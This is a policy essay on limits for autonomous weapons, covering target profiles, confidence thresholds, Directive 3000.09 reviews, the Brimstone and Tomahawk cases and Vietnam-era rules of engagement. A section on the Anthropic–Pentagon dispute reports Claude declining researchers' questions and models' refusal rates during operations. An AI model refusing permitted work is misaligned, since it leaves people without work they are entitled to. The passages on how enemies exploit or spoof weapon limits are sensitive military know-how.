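Restricting a weapon to targets that are military by nature has reduced combat effectiveness little so far. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that forces have mostly used automated systems against missiles and military aircraft, in places with hardly any civilians. The same restriction would reduce effectiveness a great deal against an army that moves in vans and keeps its ammunition in barns. A van full of soldiers is a lawful target, but the restricted weapon could not attack it, so forces would have to use another weapon. The ICRC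 would also ban autonomous weapons whose target profile represents a person. That would rule out using them for attacks aimed at infantry, who in some wars make up most of the targets.

No sensor can measure whether an object is military by nature, so people have to translate the limit into things a sensor can measure. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that operators of Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper gun set minimum and maximum values for features such as speed and angle of approach. The guns also destroy friendly targets that fall within those ranges. Suppose the captain of the ship in the earlier examples sets a minimum speed of 90 metres per second because the ship's helicopter flies at no more than 80. The helicopter would be safe, but the gun would also ignore a Geran-2, which cruises at about 50. The captain could instead remove the minimum speed and reserve a narrow corridor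 for the helicopter. The gun would then ignore only the drones that came in through the corridor.

The effect of a time limit depends on how often targets appear and how quickly the surroundings change. For example, a drone might circle over a road where a military vehicle passes every two hours on average, at random times. Each hour, there might also be a 2 percent chance that fleeing civilians start using the road. A six-hour search gives the drone a 95 percent chance of finding a target, but also an 11 percent chance that civilians have started using the road by the end. A one-hour limit cuts that risk to 2 percent and the chance of finding a target to 39 percent. A commander with enough drones could get most of the longer search's chance of finding a target and most of the shorter one's safety by checking the road again every hour before sending a new drone.

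A cap on the number of attacks protects against faults that repeat. Software that mistakes one bus for a troop carrier will probably make the same mistake with the next. But if ten drones approach a ship, a gun capped at five shots has to let at least five through. The captain would want the gun to pause after five shots and fire another five on a single order from an officer. Drones that blow themselves up on their first target need a cap on the whole operation, because with only a cap on each weapon, 50 drones could still make 50 attacks.

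Self-deactivation protects people only if it works. If the timer fails once in a hundred times, a thousand launches could leave ten live weapons behind. The December list also included a ban on weapons changing their own mission parameters. This ban keeps the other limits from shifting during a mission, but it also prevents a weapon from adapting if, for example, the enemy repaints its tanks.

### How sure the weapon has to be

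Recognition software scores how closely each object resembles a target, and the weapon attacks if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold spares more civilian objects but also more military ones. For example, a weapon with a low threshold might hit 90 percent of the military vehicles it detects and 5 percent of the civilian ones. Raising the threshold might lower those rates to 60 percent and 0.5 percent.

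| Vehicles in the area | Setting | Correct hits | Wrongful hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military, 900 civilian | Loose | 90 | 45 |
| 100 military, 900 civilian | Strict | 60 | 4.5 |
| 95 military, 5 civilian | Loose | 85.5 | 0.25 |
| 95 military, 5 civilian | Strict | 57 | 0.025 |

On the crowded road, the strict setting prevents about 40 wrongful hits but loses 30 correct ones. Where nearly all civilians have left, it prevents about 0.2 wrongful hits and loses 28.5 correct ones. With the same software and settings in both places, the strict setting is sound on the crowded road but almost certainly excessive where few civilians remain.

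Let *M* be the number of military vehicles, *C* the number of civilian ones, and *v*, as before, the number of correct attacks a commander would give up to prevent one wrongful attack. The strict setting is better when 0.045 × *C* × *v* is greater than 0.30 × *M*, which is the same as

*v* > 6.7 × *M* / *C*.

On the crowded road, the strict setting is better if *v* exceeds 0.74, so even a commander who valued sparing a civilian vehicle slightly less than hitting an enemy one should choose it. In the other place, *v* would have to exceed about 127 to justify the strict setting. A commander who would give up ten correct hits to prevent one wrongful hit (*v* = 10) should switch to the strict setting when fewer than 60 percent of the vehicles are military.

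The law may decide the choice of setting regardless of this calculation. On the crowded road, one in three hits with the loose setting is on a civilian vehicle, and it is hard to see how a commander could lawfully launch a weapon expected to do that. Even with the strict setting, one in 14 hits is on a civilian vehicle, which may well be too many to be lawful.

Suppose 50 of the 100 military vehicles, but only ten of the 900 civilian ones, are in an evacuated strip along the front. Limiting the weapon to that strip could give the commander more choices.

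| Rule | Correct hits | Wrongful hits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict everywhere | 60 | 4.5 |
| Loose in the strip, no attacks elsewhere | 45 | 0.5 |
| Loose in the strip, strict elsewhere | 75 | 5 |

Confining the weapon to the strip reduces wrongful hits to one in 91 but loses 15 correct hits compared with the strict setting everywhere. Using both settings, each in its own area, adds 15 correct hits and about half a wrongful one. One threshold for the whole front is a poor rule whether or not attacks outside the strip are lawful. If they are, the single strict setting restricts the force too much, and if they aren't, the commander should confine the weapon to the strip. A force that sets its limits separately, each as tight as somebody thinks prudent, can easily give up correct hits twice for the same protection.

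All of this assumes that the percentages hold in combat. They come from tests, and a tank under netting or a farm truck covered in mud may score quite differently from the vehicles the testers used. The commander also needs a fair estimate of how many civilians are nearby, and that number can change faster than anything else in the calculation.

### Brimstone

Commanders may refuse to use a weapon if they can't limit what it will hit. Britain's Brimstone missile went unused for several years for this reason.

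Brimstone dates back to the Cold War, when Britain wanted an air-launched missile to break up columns of tanks. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) listed requirements that included autonomous attack, several kills in one pass, operation by day and night in all weathers, and as little work as possible for the crew. The missile found its targets with a small radar in its nose. When it reached the Royal Air Force (RAF), on 31 March 2005 according to CSIS, Britain was fighting insurgents rather than tank columns.

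According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents to Brimstone's radar. The rules of engagement also required a person to watch each attack until impact. The autonomous mode was therefore unusable. In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a second seeker that homes in on laser light reflected from a target a person has chosen. The two-mode missile entered service in 2008, and the RAF Museum dates Brimstone's first operational use to 2009, four years after the RAF first received it.

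The change is usually attributed to the war in Afghanistan. FlightGlobal reported the first official confirmation of the upgrade and said it was meant to support Tornado aircraft in Iraq and then, from early the following year, in Afghanistan. In August 2011, during the campaign in Libya, Britain ordered more of the missiles to replace those it had fired there and over Afghanistan.

Laser guidance meets only part of the original requirements. Somebody has to keep the beam on one vehicle until the missile arrives, and cloud can block it. If each missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, a crew with one laser needs more than three minutes to attack ten tanks, which is a long time to stay near a column with air defences. Against a lone pickup, almost nothing is lost. The manufacturer, MBDA, kept the old fire-and-forget mode. Its *Brimstone* (2018) lists that mode alongside a laser mode and one that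 combines laser and radar, and advertises operator control as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". An air force facing tank columns in open country can still let the missiles select their own targets.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk, a cruise missile that homed in on ships with its own radar, could fly several hundred miles. The Navy withdrew it in 1994 and converted the missiles to attack land targets, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that the fleet could not identify and target ships at such distances at the time, and that a fast ship could move a long way before the missile, flying at three quarters of the speed of sound, reached it.

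At that speed, a missile needs about 31 minutes to cover 300 miles. A warship steaming at 30 knots can travel 29 km in that time, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 2,700 square kilometres. If there is one neutral ship for every 500 square kilometres of sea, the circle holds about five of them, and a missile that attacks the first ship it meets has roughly one chance in six of hitting the right one. If the Navy restricts the search to within 10 km of the target's last known position, the missile will meet few neutral ships. But if the warship is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, it has only a 12 percent chance of still being inside the search area.

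A limit on the area could therefore have made the missile safe or useful, but hardly both. It needed better information about which ship was which. The Navy planned to give the missile's successor roughly that. In June 2012 it announced plans to negotiate a contract for an anti-ship version of a newer Tomahawk with added sensors, targeting algorithms and radios, according to *BGM-109 Tomahawk Block IV*.

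It is unclear whether the Navy gave up the original missile more for fear of hitting a neutral ship or for fear of hitting nothing. Both fears arose because nobody could predict with enough confidence what would be there when the missile arrived. The Soviet fleet, the missile's main target, had also ceased to be much of a threat by 1994.

### Whether limits make commanders more willing

These two cases support an argument for control that appeals to soldiers as well as campaigners. A weapon's effectiveness depends on both how well it works and how often commanders allow its use. Suppose a missile hits 90 percent of the time on its own, but commanders approve it for only 5 missions in 100. It would average 4.5 hits per 100 missions. A version with a laser that hits 80 percent of the time, and that commanders approve for 75 missions in 100, would average 60.

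The argument is weaker in Brimstone's case. The rules of engagement kept the missile out of use, and the government could have changed those rules instead of the missile. Looser rules would have allowed its use without a new seeker, but at the risk of hitting school buses. The case therefore shows that a means of control can make a weapon much more useful under strict rules, but those rules need a separate justification. The Tomahawk is a better example for those who favour control, because looser rules would not have helped the missile find a ship that had moved.

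The argument may also apply to defensive guns. The crew of the Stark kept the Phalanx in manual because on automatic it might have shot at harmless low-flying aircraft. A captain who trusted the gun's target profile to exclude such aircraft would have had less reason to keep it in manual. But a profile that precise may not have been possible, because a jet flying low and fast can look much like a missile.

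### Changes after launch

The main objection to relying on limits is that people set them for the situation they expect. Suppose a commander chooses the loose setting for the place with 95 military and 5 civilian vehicles, and a convoy of 200 civilian cars then drives into it. The weapon can be expected to hit ten of those cars, even though the setting and the commander's information were both correct at launch.

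Sari makes a legal version of this objection. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such an object, and establishing which particular object is the target. An operator who sends a weapon to look for tanks in a valley does not yet have a particular tank to verify. Sari concludes that the operator can't fully meet the duty when activating the weapon. The ICRC, on Sari's reading, suggests that the operator must fully meet it before launch. Assessing proportionality raises the same difficulty, because it can't begin until somebody has verified the target.

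If Sari is right, the weapon has to carry out part of the verification. The confidence threshold then helps a force meet a legal duty, so engineers shouldn't choose it alone. Limiting attacks to targets that are military by nature, as the ICRC prefers, reduces the problem without removing it. A tank is still a military target an hour after launch, but its crew may have climbed out to surrender.

One proposal in Geneva would have had people remain able to intervene, using their own judgement, throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence engagement that lasts seconds. The point about time is sound for the ship's gun but weak for a drone that circles for six hours, where the obstacle is more likely to be a lost link than a lack of time.

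*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes another approach, the "advance control directive". It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. A commander would likewise authorise a weapon's actions ahead of time, after consulting experts and working with the system at length in trials and exercises. Simulators would slow down a fast weapon's actions so that people could review its decisions one at a time, and speed up those of a slow weapon, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, to keep people's attention. For swarms, testers would run many risky situations at high speed and show the commander the range of results.

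Such a directive could include conditions. The commander in the example might order the weapon to stop attacking once it has seen 50 civilian cars. Expected wrongful hits from the convoy would fall from 10 to 2.5, assuming the weapon stops in time and counts the cars correctly. Devitt leaves all limits, conditions and legal requirements to those who write each directive.

The medical comparison offers limited reassurance because a commander's mistakes harm people who never consented, whereas a badly written medical directive mainly harms the patient who wrote it. Both kinds of directive also fail in situations their writers didn't imagine. But the rehearsals would probably be worth having even without the document, since a commander who has watched a weapon go wrong 40 times in a simulator will write better limits than one who has only read the manual.

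Rehearsal helps only if the weapon later behaves as it did in the simulator. Pakistan argued in Geneva that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that this judgement is meaningful only if the weapon also behaves consistently. Russia objected that it was unclear what predictability, traceability and explainability mean or how states would apply them, according to the United Nations transcript.

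### An enemy who learns the limits

An enemy who knows a weapon's limits can use them to avoid attack. Tanks can park just outside the permitted area. Drones can fly slower than the minimum target speed set for the gun, and radar crews can keep their sets switched off until the weapon above them runs out of time. Decoys can use up a cap on attacks. If a weapon with a cap of four attacks meets four tanks and 16 perfect decoys, it will hit 0.8 tanks on average. An enemy who learned of the humane condition in the commander's directive could also send 50 civilian cars down the road to switch the weapon off.

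An enemy can also attack a limit by sending false navigation signals. A weapon must locate itself correctly to stay inside a perimeter, so false signals may lead it to search outside it.

Keeping the figures secret is part of the answer, and the UN measures leave room for that. An enemy learns very little from a treaty that requires some limit on area and duration without giving figures. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with national security in mind. Commanders can also vary the figures. If every radar-hunting drone stops searching after two hours, a radar crew will keep its radar off for two hours. If the time varies between one hour and six, a crew that wants to be safe has to keep it off for six, and the attacker's aircraft can fly past in the meantime even if the drones destroy nothing.

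A ban on whole classes of target is harder to hide, especially if it is in a treaty. An army that knows autonomous weapons will spare anything that isn't military by nature may put its ammunition in delivery vans. The attacker can still go after the vans with weapons that a person aims, as Tornado crews did with pickup trucks, but that again requires staff, time and often a communications link. How much the ban reduces combat effectiveness depends on how many weapons of this kind the attacker still has, and on whether the enemy can fight well out of delivery vans, which a tank battalion can't.

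## Reviews before fielding and restrictions set by suppliers

In the United States, some autonomous weapons must pass two reviews by senior Pentagon officials before they reach a unit, where a commander can set limits on their use. A company whose AI model goes into a weapon may also add its own restrictions. These steps don't slow a gun crew's response to an attack, but the crew may have to wait months to receive the gun.

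### The two senior reviews

The service that wants a weapon first determines whether the weapon needs senior review. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires this review for every autonomous weapon unless it fits an exemption or an earlier approval covers it. A weapon under review needs unanimous approval from three officials before formal development, and from three officials again before fielding.

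| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | The service has demonstrated it with the actual interface, training and tactics |
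| Performance | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it |
| Failures | The design makes them rarer and less harmful | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

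Formal development begins only after the preliminary design, so engineers can experiment before then without senior approval. Using a prototype operationally counts as fielding, but tests and exercises don't.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode that is meant to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in great numbers;
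- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

In the last three groups the weapon may target only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.

The ship's gun from the earlier examples falls into the second group, so the captain can switch it to automatic without approval from Washington. A drone that steers itself to a truck its pilot has locked on to is semi-autonomous and also exempt. But a drone sent to look for tanks in a valley needs both reviews, because under the directive a model of tank is not a "specific target group". Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review, and a commander needs specific approval to use one outside its exemption.

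In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive also requires testing and legal review in other parts, which the waiver clause doesn't mention, so on its face a waiver leaves those requirements in place.

### Whether the directive blocks autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the US directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. President Trump criticised US policy from the opposite side in June 2026, complaining that earlier administrations had slowed the military's adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy.

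Little in the directive's text suggests that it blocks autonomous weapons. It bans no class of weapon, and it defines "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The experts Breaking Defense interviewed about the 2023 revision thought it made the process clearer, with a flow chart and a working group to advise the services, without adding major new limits.

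The directive's senior reviews are for weapons that can attack without an operator's approval, so the directive does not guarantee that an operator will always be in the loop, as officials sometimes suggest. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, for example, a Defense Department official maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Human Rights Watch cites congressional research from 2019 that found no weapon known to have gone through senior review in the seven years since the Pentagon introduced it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore know of no approvals or refusals, and can't count waivers or months of delay. Perhaps every weapon the services wanted was exempt. The directive may also have deterred them from proposing weapons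 that would need six approvals from four busy people.

The best argument that the procedure is too slow is that software may need to change faster than it can be reviewed. A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Suppose an enemy changes its camouflage and jamming every two months, and the two reviews together take three months. If each change needs new approval, the approved version will always be out of date. The reviewers can avoid this by approving a range of future updates in advance, and the directive already requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. It sets no deadline for the reviews, but a revision could easily add one.

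### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, though it doesn't name a rule to drop. It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so an official could cite it to support either a looser or a stricter directive.

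The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one quietly, since NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure. Until a new text appears, outsiders can judge only the 2023 version.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also raised a strategic risk that supporters of faster fielding tend to leave out. If an American weapon kills civilians in an allied country, that country may close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy has a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians there. The closures after one such incident could keep far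 more weapons out of a war than a slow review would.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiments described earlier, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology. But he wanted Congress to write into law that humans make decisions about force. A Senate bill would partly do this. It would require human judgment in planning attacks, though it would not define what that involves, and would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons.

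### Counting delay as a risk

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. His memo of 28 September 2026 covers American bases, critical infrastructure and other sites at home. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), the memo requires officials to treat any delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. It also orders a single process for granting authority to operate, the permission a system needs before it can go into service. Tested systems should receive that permission in days or weeks instead of months.

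The bottlenecks in the memo include permission to use radio frequencies, safety reviews and authority to operate. Most defences against drones are probably exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09, provided someone supervises them. If a base has waited months for a counter-drone system, the delay is therefore more likely to come from frequency permission than from senior review.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, that changed how legal reviews reach the Pentagon's lawyers. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. This gives officials a reason not to delay good systems, for which they are usually not penalised, whereas approving a bad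 one may end their career. But recording only delays and denials biases officials toward approval. An official who refuses a jammer that would have disrupted a nearby airport's radios is recorded for inaction, while a colleague who approves it is not recorded unless something goes wrong. The task force could correct this by also recording failures after approval and checking later which refusals were right.

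### The ten AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of the Pentagon's AI safeguards on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the auditors looked at ten, including automatic target recognition. They asked an official from each project about six principles for responsible AI, which the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the answers:

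- six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations;
- four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the principles;
- three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked for them. The third is worse because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, and a project whose own staff don't know about monitoring is not ready for that review. However, some of the ten projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The ten selected projects also can't show how common these gaps are among the other 368.

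The staffing figures are more certain. In February the division responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and in April 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that was supposed to solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Giving each of the 378 uses one week of an expert's time a year would require about eight people, and the division's three could cover fewer than 150 uses.

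Such shortages can make oversight both slower and weaker, because project teams with questions wait longer for answers or go ahead without them. Officials told the GAO that better access to expertise would help them apply the principles. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage and to give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

Hegseth argued in January that in military AI the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That could be true of only some weapons, and the Pentagon will have trouble telling which ones without enough people to examine the weapons.

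### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict a weapon through its contract or the way it trains a model. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic's Claude models were reportedly already helping with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

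In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted two exceptions. It would not allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable and thought such weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It also refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights. Accounts differ over who was changing the terms. Harris and Cho write that Anthropic said it had requested the exceptions during negotiations, while Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the Pentagon wanted to remove existing safeguards.

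After the talks broke down, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The war with Iran, in which Maven reportedly ran Claude, began the next day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

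NSPM-11 then made part of the Pentagon's position general policy. The memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

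The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. The judges held that the second law didn't require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Its challenge was still open when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) appeared on 13 November.

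Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision first and supplied the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that the ban would discourage other companies from setting safeguards and cut the government off from Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.

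The exception for autonomous weapons has probably done little by itself to reduce the armed forces' combat effectiveness. Guns like Phalanx and drones that home in on a truck don't need a large language model to fire, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that is right, Anthropic's exception ruled out something the Pentagon was not doing. Losing Claude for everything else did more harm, and that resulted from the Pentagon's response to the exception. The Pentagon can answer that it may need such weapons later and that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use them within the law. That is a serious argument about authority, but it isn't evidence that the armed forces have lost any engagements because of the exception.

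Whether the exception would prevent harm depends on how well the Pentagon's own reviews work. If Claude is as unreliable in this role as Anthropic says, a weapon built on it should fail the fielding review under Directive 3000.09, and the exception would add nothing. The exception would matter if the reviewers missed the problem, or if the deputy secretary waived the review in an emergency. A supplier knows things about its model that the reviewers may not, so its refusal is a partly independent check. But a supplier knows little about the battle, doesn't answer to voters, and could overestimate or underestimate its model's reliability.

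### Refusals during an operation

The Pentagon's strongest practical worry was that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. The appeals court found this worry reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two incidents. At one agency, Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic had separately objected that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

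These incidents show that refusals happen, but not how often. A commander choosing a model needs to know whether Claude refuses one legitimate military request in ten or one in ten thousand, and whether rival models do better. The court didn't need a refusal rate, because it asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. The obvious test would have officers write several hundred lawful requests of the kind they send in operations, put the same requests to each model, and count outright refusals and evasive answers separately. It should also include some unlawful requests, since a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

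Even a low refusal rate can matter when software carries out a long task alone. If an AI agent prepares an operation in 50 steps and has a 1 percent chance of refusing at each, it will finish without interruption only about 60 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent per step, it will finish about 95 percent of the time. If a second model takes over whenever the first refuses, and each refuses independently 1 percent of the time, the task will be completed more than 99 percent of the time. The second model adds much less if both refuse the same requests, which may happen when two companies train their models on similar rules.

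A restriction in a contract does less damage than an unexpected refusal because planners know about it in advance, as they do with a limit set before launch, and can use another model. A force is worst off when nobody knows what the model will refuse until an operation is under way. Whether or not the supplier has agreed to permit any lawful use, a military can reduce that danger by testing for refusals before fielding the model and by keeping a person or a second model ready to take over.

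### Late weapons and weapons that fail

Counter-drone defences show the harm that late fielding can do. Unauthorised drones have recently been appearing over American bases in growing numbers, some reportedly in coordinated groups, while getting authority to operate a system against them could take months. In the United States, the harm so far seems to be mostly the risk of surveillance and disruption, but at a base under attack by Geran drones the same delay would lead to deaths.

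In 2003, crews took Patriot to war with a defect that testers had found but the crews' training did not cover. The two shootdowns that followed killed three airmen and led to the order that effectively took Patriot out of combat. Today, a Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt from senior review because it is a supervised defence against missiles. Ordinary testing would therefore have to catch the defect, and someone would have to tell the people who train the crews.

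How long a review should take depends on the harm the delay would cause. In an illustrative case, a navy at war wants a new gun that would save three sailors a month. There is a 20 percent chance that the gun has a serious defect, in which case it saves nobody and kills 60 people before anyone corrects it. A one-month review finds half of such defects, and a six-month review finds 70 percent.

| Review | Expected deaths from delay | Expected deaths from missed defects | Total in wartime | Total if the review ends before the war |
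|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One month | 2.4 | 6 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Six months | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18 | 3.6 |

In wartime the one-month review is best, and the six-month review is worse than none. The six-month review would then be better than the one-month review only if the chance of a serious defect were above about 56 percent, and a navy that thinks a defect is that likely should probably not buy the gun. If the navy can finish the review before the war starts, the six-month review is clearly the best choice.

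*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes 13 GAO recommendations meant to improve the Pentagon's testing and also get weapons to troops faster. By contrast, Directive 3000.09 has no provision for shortening its senior reviews. The deputy secretary can waive them in an emergency, but in this example a shorter review would save more lives than either the full review or none.

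## What happened when armies tightened or loosened limits on force

Armed forces have published hardly any comparisons of the same autonomous weapon under tighter and looser limits. But they have often changed the limits on human soldiers and pilots during a war, and good records exist for some of those changes. The best-documented examples include changes to the limits on air combat over Vietnam and Iraq and on air strikes in Afghanistan.

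### What these wars can and cannot show

Such cases can show how many targets a force loses by waiting or holding fire, because that loss doesn't depend much on whether a person or a machine fires. An enemy jet that escapes while a pilot tries to identify it would also escape a drone that had to wait for the same information.

These cases are much weaker evidence of what happens when a machine gets more freedom. A pilot with wider permission to fire can still hold back, while an autonomous weapon attacks whenever its sensors detect a match, so the same change in the rules could cause more wrongful attacks by the weapon than by the pilot. The cases may also overstate the effect of tighter limits, because soldiers who fear punishment sometimes apply a rule more strictly than its author intended, and software doesn't. A software fault is also present in every copy of the weapon, while a crew's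 mistake is usually limited to that crew.

Armies also seldom change only the limits on force. They tighten limits after a scandal, or when a new commander brings a new strategy, and they loosen them when better equipment arrives. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effects of the new limits with those of the other changes.

### Identification by sight over Vietnam

The F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter in the Vietnam War, carried the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that its crew could fire at an aircraft more than 16 km away, too far to see whose it was. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001), an Air Force study, describes how crews went back to identifying targets by eye because they distrusted shots that might hit other Americans. Rules of engagement required this at some times and places, according to the think tank CSBA, but crews chose much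 of the restraint themselves.

There was good reason for this limit. Friendly aircraft answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, but the sets of the 1960s often failed, and only a few North Vietnamese MiG fighters might be flying among hundreds of American aircraft. Suppose there were 4 MiGs and 200 American aircraft, and 5 percent of the American sets had failed. Ten American aircraft would be silent along with the 4 MiGs, so a crew that fired at a silent aircraft would be firing at an American one 10 times out of 14. Patriot crews in 2003 also faced few enemy aircraft among many friendly ones.

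American crews shot down about 190 aircraft in the war, only two of them from beyond visual range. The limit on long-range shots may have prevented fewer kills than it appears, because crews did take some of these shots and nearly all of them missed, according to *Promise and Reality* (Higby 2005), a paper for the US Air War College.

| Sparrow shots | Fired | Kills | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
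| Within visual range, 1965–68 | 288 | 26 | 9% |
| Beyond visual range, 1965–68 | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Within visual range, 1971–73 | 248 | 28 | 11% |
| Beyond visual range, 1971–73 | 28 | 2 | 7% |

Sixty-one long-range shots are too few to prove that such shots were less accurate than close ones, but they suggest that the rule wasn't holding back a very effective weapon. At the combined hit rate of about 3 percent, another hundred long-range shots would have hit three aircraft. If crews had fired them at silent aircraft in the example above, two of the three would have been American. More accurate missiles would have made this worse. With ten times the accuracy, the hundred shots would have brought down about 9 MiGs and 24 American aircraft.

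The count of missile shots leaves out part of the cost. An F-4 crew had to fly close to a MiG to identify it by sight. This often led to a turning fight, and the MiG-17 turned better. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that American aircraft shot down 118 MiGs and lost 55 of their own between 1965 and 1968, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. The Air Force's ratio had been 4.7 to 1 in the first years of the Korean War.

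Poor missiles and training help to explain the decline. Testers had predicted before the war that the Sparrow would hit 71 percent of the time, but they had mostly used drones that flew high and didn't manoeuvre. The Air Force's standard six-month course for fighter pilots included more than 100 missions against ground targets and only six against other aircraft. *The Phantom Menace* (Hankins, 2013) traces such choices to an American doctrine that played down air combat.

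The Navy tried to fix the training by opening its Top Gun school in late 1968, and more than 200 of its aviators had completed the course by mid-1972. In that year's fighting the Navy shot down roughly twelve aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force stayed near two to one. The Navy achieved this mainly with the Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile, so its pilots didn't need permission to fire at targets they couldn't see. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Navy fought closer to the coast, where controllers on its ships could warn pilots about approaching MiGs.

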